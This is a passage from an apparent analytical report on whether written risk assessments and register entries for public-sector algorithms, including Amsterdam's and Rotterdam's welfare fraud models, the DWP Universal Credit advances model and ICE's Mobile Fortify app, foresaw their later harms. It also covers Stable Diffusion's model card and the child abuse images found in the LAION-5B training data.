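| The app failing to recognise a valid proof of vaccination | No published count of such failures | Not borne out |
| A fault in saved forms marking vaccinated travellers as subject to quarantine | About 10,200 people affected between 28 June and 20 July 2022 | Out of scope |
| The app sending quarantine orders that no officer had decided on | Officers saw the travellers as exempt, but the app sent the orders anyway | Missed |

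## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, stopped after a trial

Canadian officials discovered the fault in ArriveCAN only after it had affected travellers, but Amsterdam's welfare department limited the damage from its algorithm by running a trial first. In 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, a model that selected applications for investigation. The department then dropped Smart Check because it could not show that the model treated people fairly, although earlier bias tests had looked good.

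Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. Their main article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), draws on a technical analysis by Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

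The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, and had used an algorithm to help find suspects. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How the model selected applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to the investigations department. The city designed Smart Check to take over this first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

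The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label recorded an official's judgement, not proof of fraud, and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs, such as postcodes, that might stand in for ethnicity.

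Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up contributions from its inputs in a way that lets staff see what raised or lowered a score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city described what happened next in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*:

1. An enforcement officer decided whether the application really needed investigating.
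2. If it did, another officer investigated and gave an opinion. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced.
3. An employee of the income department made the final decision.

Nobody lost a benefit because of a score alone, but an investigation could delay money that the applicant urgently needed.

### The advisers approved and the welfare clients objected

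The city completed a DPIA, a human rights assessment designed for algorithms, and an AI impact assessment. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council did not. This advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it told the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, lists three objections:

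- The model would discriminate, for example by treating a person's year of birth as a sign of risk.
- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and other inputs, then continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He may have been right, since a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that even a right of appeal barely changed benefit recipients' rejection of AI in welfare decisions. The city abolished the council in January 2024, explaining in its official decision that an evaluation had found the arrangement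 was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected. He warned in a letter that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a group might still leave it biased against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the trial.

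### Which wrong flags count as unfair?

The developers had to choose a definition of fairness, and the choice largely determined whether the model looked biased. Lighthouse published error rates for the original model, and the table converts them into numbers of people.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
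| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but among applicants whose papers were in order, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once.

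Amsterdam chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This aim is defensible, but meeting it can still leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the model had wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37 percent of the non-Dutch ones.

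### How the city corrected the model

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found them biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

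The developers then used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. It is meant to stop the model from treating a characteristic common in one group as a sign of trouble merely because staff found more trouble in that group. The following hypothetical set of 200 old cases shows how it works.

| Old cases | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
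| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, problem applications are equally common in both groups, so inputs that merely reveal someone's group are less useful for prediction. In Amsterdam, the correction removed nearly all of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals on the old applications. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

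Around the start of the trial, the city published a register entry in which it wrote that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also wrote that the model was better than staff at picking out applications to investigate and would lead to fewer needless investigations. The entry named no group that the model might treat worse. The city has since marked the model as out of use, but the September 2025 version of the entry still contained these claims.

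### What happened in the trial

Published accounts differ on when the trial ran, placing its start between April and June 2023 and its end in July or August. The table shows which applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Characteristic | Caseworkers | Original model, past applications | Reweighted model, past applications | Reweighted model, live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
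| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Children | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The city had corrected only for nationality. Its bias analysis did not cover parents, and Lighthouse found that reweighting had widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

The two published accounts of how well the model performed contradict each other. Lighthouse found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and that its flags were about as likely to be right. More people therefore faced needless investigations. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

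Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is more convincing than the city's because Lighthouse published the data behind its analysis, while the city's summary gives no figures. But neither comparison with caseworkers is very reliable. According to Lighthouse, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first check during the trial, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. The main article, however, reports that a human reviewed the same applications, which would have allowed a comparison if that review was independent of the model.

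Both accounts of the bias could be right. Suppose the trial covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be about 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, chance would produce such a gap only about 4 percent of the time. So a gap can be real in the trial and still be weak evidence of how the model would treat later applicants.

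### Why the bias changed direction

The excess of flags is the easier problem to explain. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance of being so. A score of 0.56 therefore multiplies the odds by 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7 percent of new applicants need investigating, the odds start at 7 to 93, or 0.075. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 0.096, a chance of about 9 percent. About nine in ten applications just above the threshold would then be false alarms.

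The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but it is less clear why the bias reversed. The lower share of applications worth investigating does not explain it. In the earlier example with 150 wrong flags in each group, innocent non-Dutch applicants were still more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. If those rates had stayed the same while nearly every application was in order, a larger share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged, but the opposite happened.

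A more plausible explanation is that the correction fitted only the training cases. Nationality was not an input, so reweighting could work only by changing how the model treated other information. For example, if having several past addresses was common among non-Western applicants, the reweighted model might have learned to add fewer points for it. That would remove the gap only as long as addresses, nationality and errors remained related in the same way. The training cases were people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, whereas the trial covered everyone who applied, and for this wider group a correction of the same size could easily be too strong.

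Staff judgement may also have contributed. Officials decided whether each flag was right, and they may have applied different standards in the trial than in the old investigations. Nobody has separated these effects from each other or from chance.

### Rotterdam used its model for four years

Rotterdam did much less to check a similar model, which it built with the consulting firm Accenture. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 people already receiving welfare, and each year it investigated roughly 1,000 of those with the highest scores. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the model for an investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished as *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, fluency in Dutch, and caseworkers' opinions of a person's appearance.

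To isolate the effect of sex, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, labelled everyone a man in one and a woman in the other, and compared the scores. It did the same for other characteristics. Women, parents, young people and those who spoke poor Dutch got higher scores. Lighthouse had no data on whether these groups broke the rules more often, so its test, unlike Amsterdam's analysis, did not measure wrong flags.

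Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old with a chronic illness, entered her details into the reconstruction. When she changed the sex from male to female, her score rose from just above 0.4 to 0.51. The model had selected her for investigation in 2021, and she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

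The city's evaluation also found that the model was only 50 percent better at identifying rule-breakers than random selection. Its developers had written a script to test whether the high-risk group contained too many people of one sex, age or district, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's public auditor, warned in 2021 that the data the model used were likely to produce biased results. It singled out fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination. It also criticised the city for not checking whether its algorithms were better than the methods they replaced. Rotterdam paused the model that year and later told Lighthouse that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. The auditors raised the concern about Dutch fluency without the journalists' experiment, so someone could have raised it in 2017.

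### Did the assessment work, or only the trial?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs in Amsterdam, stopped the trial. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. De Koning and some colleagues had wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

Careful assessment arguably succeeded here. The city looked for bias, found it, tried to correct it, tested the result on a limited number of people and abandoned the model when the correction failed. The trial was informative because the city had already defined fairness and measured how its caseworkers performed. Rotterdam had a test for bias but did not use it, and its model kept selecting people for four years.

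On a less favorable reading, the assessments would not have stopped the model. The data protection officer, the outside consultants and the tests on past applications all supported going ahead, and the register entry was wrong about women and probably about needless investigations. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, argued in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can really establish discrimination only after it has happened.

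The evidence favours this second view of the written assessments, but it also shows the value of testing. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves in use. Live trials can provide that evidence, but they expose real people to a model that may be wrong. Amsterdam might have reduced this risk by first running the reweighted model on new applications without consequences for the applicants, as it had with the original version. A large enough test of this kind could have revealed the reversal before any investigator acted on the new flags.

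The trial supported the welfare clients' fear of discrimination, although the groups affected were not the ones most people had worried about. The clients also objected to the intrusion, and that objection did not depend on the trial's results. If 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, as the council estimated, that would be fewer than 50 of the nearly 1,600, and even a perfectly fair model would have processed every applicant's data to find them. The city could reasonably have disagreed with this objection, since it also wanted to catch honest mistakes that might leave people in debt, and better bias tests would not have settled the question.

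Stopping the model left an unfair process in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Hardly any model could meet that standard, and Amsterdam's caseworkers did not meet it either.

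### Verdicts

There is unusually good evidence that the city heeded the warning about non-Western applicants. It recorded the bias, changed the model in response, and then did not find the same bias in the trial. The warning still counts as not borne out under the definitions used for the other cases. The Participation Council and de Zwart wrote objections, not impact assessments, but their warnings came before the trial and can be judged the same way. This report gives no verdict on Rotterdam's model because the Court of Audit's warning came after four years of use.

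| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wrong flags for non-Dutch and non-Western applicants | After reweighting, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged | City's bias test, 2022 | Not borne out |
| More wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants | Found in the trial; the city considered its bias analysis inconclusive | Register entry, 2023 | Missed |
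| More wrong flags for parents | Found by Lighthouse; the city had not tested for it | Register entry, 2023 | Missed |
| More needless investigations | Found by Lighthouse; the city's summary reports fewer false positives | Register entry, 2023 | Missed |
| Discrimination by the model | Gaps affecting women, Dutch applicants and parents, not the age bias that the council had named | Participation Council's advice, 2022 | Foreseen in general terms |
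| Hidden bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women | Not measured | De Zwart's letter | Not borne out |

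## Entries in British and American government registers

Amsterdam registered its fraud model around the start of the trial, so residents could read about it early. Britain's welfare department registered a comparable model about four years after it began using it. In the United States, immigration officers had been scanning faces with a phone app for eight months before the app appeared in the federal inventory. Outsiders had raised the main concerns about the British and American systems by the time they were registered, but neither entry stated them explicitly.

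### What an entry must contain

The British government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard on 29 November 2021. The first tier of a record was a short explanation for general readers, and the second gave details in five categories, including "a list of risks, mitigations, and impact assessments conducted", according to Data in government's official blog post *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021). The standard mainly concerns tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal directly with the public, according to the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Departments write their own answers and may leave out exempt information.

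The government later made the standard mandatory for central departments, but they were slow to comply. Tech Monitor reported that in late 2024 the register listed nine tools, while other records pointed to at least 55 in use across the public sector. Some of the 55 may belong to councils or police forces, which the requirement does not cover. By May 2025 the register held over 50 records, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

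American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order, which Congress later turned into law. Three years after the order, the Government Accountability Office found most of the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists what an agency must do for such a system:

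- test it before deployment and complete an AI impact assessment;
- monitor it for harmful effects and train the people who operate it;
- provide a fail-safe that limits harm;
- let affected people appeal, and let users give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or "safely discontinue" the system. The memorandum presumes that some uses, including law enforcement and biometrics, are high-impact, but officials can exempt a particular system from these duties by deciding that it is not. Pilots limited in scale and duration are also exempt, although agencies should still follow the rules where practicable.

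The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used the first exception heavily. In the inventory it released on 28 January 2026, it classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It listed another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only produced addresses, which were not a principal basis for any decision.

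These classifications largely determine how much the public learns. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* found that more than 80 percent of the risk management fields appeared to be empty. The department had classified 154 of the 205 active uses, or 75 percent, as not high-impact, and the rules did not require those safeguards for them, so the empty fields are not necessarily evidence of widespread neglect.

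### The Universal Credit advances model

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests, mixed with a control sample, to an employee. The employee decides whether to pay without knowing if the model generated the referral.

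DWP began using the model in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, an account of a National Audit Office report. The auditors also said that DWP ran weekly fairness checks because of some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. A minister told MPs that there were no plans to publish details of the algorithms, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*.

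In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page internal fairness analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". DWP had redacted the findings on how these characteristics affected people's treatment, so readers could tell that the model treated groups differently, but not by how much or in whose favour.

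Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its bias analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. DWP published the figures on 17 July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). They cover requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compare each group with the largest group of its kind.

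DWP published two ratios, one for how likely the model was to flag a request and one for how likely a flag was to be right, but not the underlying rates. The last column of the table therefore uses a hypothetical case in which the model flagged 100 of every 10,000 requests from each comparison group, and staff refused 40 of the flagged requests and paid the other 60.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right | Wrong flags per 10,000 requests (comparison group: 60) |
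|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | 86 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times | 89 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | 215 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | 139 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times | 75 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 times | 0.55 times | 29 |

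People aged 55 to 65 fared worst of the groups in the table. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were less often justified. People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data, so DWP was right to urge caution about that figure. DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

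A flag was about as likely to be right for foreign nationals as for British nationals, but many more honest foreign nationals were flagged. Whatever the true rates were, DWP's ratios imply at least 2.27 times as many wrong flags per request for foreign nationals as for British nationals.

DWP called the result for couples "good" because both ratios were below 1. This is a weak test because it checks only whether the two ratios fall on the same side of 1. A flag on a couple was about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single claimant. In the example, couples get more wrong flags than single people even though the model flags them less often.

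The most surprising result is that the model flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as others, since the Public Law Project had described it as discriminating against disabled people. The earlier analysis may have covered a different period, and DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law. Still, by redacting the details, DWP may have left people fearing the opposite disparity.

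In all these figures, a flag counts as correct if an employee refused the payment, but a refusal is weaker evidence than proof of fraud. DWP did not test for bias by race or sex, because fewer than 70 percent of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

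### What DWP put in the register

DWP published its register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, five months after these figures. The form has separate fields for impact assessments and for risks and mitigations. DWP filled both with the same statement, that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on legitimate claimants". The entry linked to the fairness assessment but did not include any of the ratios or mention that DWP had promised to retrain the model because of them.

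DWP used the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold 17 answers, including the model's name and how often staff use it. According to Big Brother Watch, internal documents show that the model scores almost a million requests a year.

DWP wrote more favourably in the entry about the model's benefits, saying it had helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. In the same month, DWP's top official gave MPs a more modest figure. His letter, Schofield (2025), *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. He argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly, but acknowledged that DWP had no formal programme for measuring exactly how many requests were fraudulent.

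The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, also looked into the model and closed the case in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP had shown it classified information indicating that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But Amsterdam's model did not use nationality either, and it still flagged people of different nationalities at different rates. The IMA also counted the existence of the register entry as an assurance, although the entry's risk fields contain only DWP's own conclusion.

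DWP sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). By November, DWP was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

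### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to identify people they stop. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the matching software. If the software finds no match, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone. The government databases the app uses hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Most of the 2025 dates below come from Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

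| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Officials write a privacy threshold analysis, a first check on whether a system needs a full privacy assessment |
| 20 May 2025 | The app goes into use |
| 26 June 2025 | The news site 404 Media reveals the app from leaked emails |
| July 2025 | DHS updates its AI inventory without listing the app |
| 29 October 2025 | DHS says it will not "confirm or deny" its law enforcement capabilities |
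| 28 January 2026 | DHS lists the app, with its impact assessment "in-progress" |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for the required safeguards |
| July 2026 | DHS updates the inventory again and fills in most of the risk sections |

The threshold analysis was more informative than the inventory entry that followed a year later. Officials wrote in it that ICE would not let people decline a scan, that officers could scan anyone regardless of citizenship, and that the government would keep the pictures for 15 years even if they matched nobody. The analysis became public only because 404 Media obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

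The analysis also concluded that the app required a privacy impact assessment. Privacy officers at the two agencies then decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", according to the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), in which the privacy group EPIC and its allies objected to the app. One of the documents the officers relied on assessed an enforcement database, not a phone app for scanning people on the street.

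DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the app as deployed and high-impact. DHS marked the impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as "in-progress". Eight months after deployment, it also marked pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". Under potential impacts, it wrote only that these "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

At least one error has become public. During an immigration raid in Oregon, the app returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The woman was already in custody, so the wrong names did not cause her detention. But ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, whereas DHS wrote in the inventory that the software returns "possible matches". An officer who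 treated a possible match as definitive could deport or release the wrong person.

One documented case is not enough to estimate how often the app is wrong. ICE had used it about 100,000 times by early February 2026, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. WIRED also reported that the app cannot reliably verify identity, and that DHS approved it after dismantling its central privacy reviews.

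The courts may not settle the matter soon. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026 over its wider immigration operations in the area, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) lists the case as ongoing. The plaintiffs mainly claim that DHS exceeded its powers by deploying Border Patrol far from any border, so a judgment might not address the app's accuracy.

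### How often do harmful systems appear in a register first?

No systematic count exists of harmful systems that were registered before their harm became known. Making one would require a list of harmful systems compiled independently of the registers, with the date of each system's first entry and the date its harm became known. The nearest figures are from Britain in late 2024, when nine tools were registered and at least 55 were known to exist. At most about one in six of those 55 had an entry. Harmful tools could be less likely than others to have one, if departments prefer not to advertise them, or more likely, if scrutiny forces departments to register them.

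Some well-known failures, such as the South Wales cameras and the exam grading model, could not have appeared in the British register because they came before its 2021 standard.

It can also be hard to tell whether an entry describes the system that caused the harm. NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training. DHS then listed a résumé-screening tool in its inventory, but FedScoop could not establish whether it was the same one. Incident records are also hard to interpret. OECD's *ICE Deploys AI-Powered Facial Recognition App for Field Identification* (2025) dates Mobile Fortify's harms to 26 June 2025, the day the press revealed the app, but an automated monitor inferred those harms from news articles.

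Inventory dates can also mislead. In January 2026 DHS listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July it said deployment had begun in June 2025. Someone whose interview depended on the tool, and who checked the inventory between those two updates, would have concluded that it was not in use.

A missing entry should count as a failure in its own right. Someone who does not know that a model flagged them cannot question the flag, and outside researchers do not know what to test. If only written predictions counted, a department could avoid being marked down for missing a harm by publishing nothing.

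### The governments' defences

DWP's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Its human review is better than most because the employee does not know which requests the model flagged, and so cannot simply defer to it. However, the review does not change who has to wait. Honest applicants whom the model flagged were typically paid one day later than those who passed automatically. That day matters to someone with no money, but it is a much smaller harm than a refusal.

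DHS makes a similar argument for exempting systems from the high-impact rules, saying that most of them only support decisions. This argument is harder to verify because an officer may never learn that a tool's suggestion was wrong.

Both governments also cite security as a reason to withhold information. Fraudsters who knew the model's inputs could tailor their requests to avoid a flag, which is a good reason to withhold the inputs but a poor one to withhold findings on how the model treats different groups. DWP redacted such findings in late 2024, published comparable ones the following July, and still considered the model an effective control.

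DHS had a better excuse for its unfinished assessments, at least in January 2026, because the deadline was still two months away. It also deserves some credit for publicly admitting how much remained undone. But the deadline passed in April, and the update didn't come until July. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked what had happened to these systems between April and July, since the rules required agencies to stop using any that did not comply.

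Some of the July changes also reduced what the public could see. ICE changed the status of a licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its risk management answers. CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and removed the answers it had already published.

### Verdicts

The register entries appeared roughly four years after the advances model launched and eight months after Mobile Fortify did. The verdicts on them therefore show only whether a reader could have learned of the harm from the entry. The privacy threshold analysis preceded the app, so it counts as a prediction.

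| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advances model flagging older people more often, with less reason | Ages 55–65 flagged 2.8 times as often as ages 35–44; flags 0.58 times as likely to be right | Register entry, December 2025 | Missed |
| The advances model flagging more honest foreign nationals | At least 2.27 times as many wrong flags per request | Register entry, December 2025 | Missed |
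| Slower payment for honest applicants | A median delay of one day | Register entry, December 2025 | Foreseen |
| Mobile Fortify scanning people without consent, including citizens | About 100,000 uses by February 2026; Bloomberg reported scans of American protesters | Privacy threshold analysis, February 2025 | Foreseen |
| Mobile Fortify identifying people wrongly | Two wrong names for one woman in Oregon; overall error rate unknown | Inventory entry, January 2026 | Missed |

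## Image generators and sexual images made without consent

DWP and DHS left the main concerns about their systems out of their register entries. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, did publish a list of misuses, and it came close to describing the sexual images of real people that later spread online. But they also published the model itself, so they had no way to enforce the list.

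Stable Diffusion turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. During training, software adds random noise to captioned images and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

### What the model card covered

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser wrote CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, named after the German university research group that released the model. They reserved the model for research and listed misuses, including these:

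- Pretending to be, or depicting, a real person who has not agreed to it.
- "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it."
- "demeaning, dehumanizing, or otherwise harmful representations of people".

The line about sexual content protects viewers, not the people in the pictures. Someone who made a fake nude of a colleague and showed it only to friends who agreed to see it would not have breached it, though they would probably have breached the other two. Rombach and Esser had copied the whole section from the card for DALL-E Mini, an earlier generator, noting that it "applies in the same way". The section is therefore weak evidence that anyone had considered how people would use this model, which could produce photorealistic images.

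The developers trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images on the web. They warned that this dataset "contains adult material and is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". For later versions they selected images that were large, scored well for appearance and probably had no watermark. None of the filters they described removed sexual or illegal content. They also had not removed duplicates, and noticed that the model had partly memorised repeated images.

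On bias, they wrote that "white and western cultures are often set as the default" and that the model handled other languages worse than English. They did not discuss how the model depicted women.

### What a list can do once the files are public

CompVis released the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. A list of prohibited uses still has some value: a company building a product can see which filters it needs, a website that hosts altered versions has a standard for removing them, and users cannot claim they didn't know the rules. But the developers cannot recall the copies people run on their own computers or see what they type into them.

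Gupta (2024) pointed out in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* that, by early 2024, anyone with a laptop could use one-click tools to download an image model, run it and train it further. A user can also switch off a model's filter and publish the altered version. One version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is called "sd-nsfw" ("nsfw" stands for "not safe for work"). Its model card contains the same text on misuse as the original model's card.

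Another version on Hugging Face, Safe Stable Diffusion, also has the list, but its developers added a feature that reduces unwanted content. This protects people from users who keep the default settings, but nobody has to use the safer version. Users disliked the later, more heavily filtered releases of Stable Diffusion, and in late 2023 the older version 1.5 was still the most popular model for explicit images. The developers of an open model therefore have the most control before release, when they choose the training data and decide whether to publish the weights.

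### Child abuse images in the training data

In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers used hashing, which converts an image into a short digital fingerprint. Comparing these fingerprints with those of known abuse images reveals matches without anyone having to look at the pictures.

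Stanford Internet Observatory researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B after checking only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, gives a lower figure of "hundreds of known images". The true total was probably higher, because the researchers' method could find only images that somebody had already identified. But the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained only on the part of LAION-5B with English captions, so it may not have learned from all the images they found.

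A thousand images are only about one in 5.8 million of the 5.8 billion in the dataset. The Stanford group still thought that they probably influenced what image generators could produce, and that their presence compounded the abuse of victims who appeared several times, Fortune (2023) reported. The repetition matters because Rombach and Esser had seen the model memorise duplicates. But a model could combine what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children, so removing the illegal images would not necessarily stop it from generating such images. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, took it down for a safety check.

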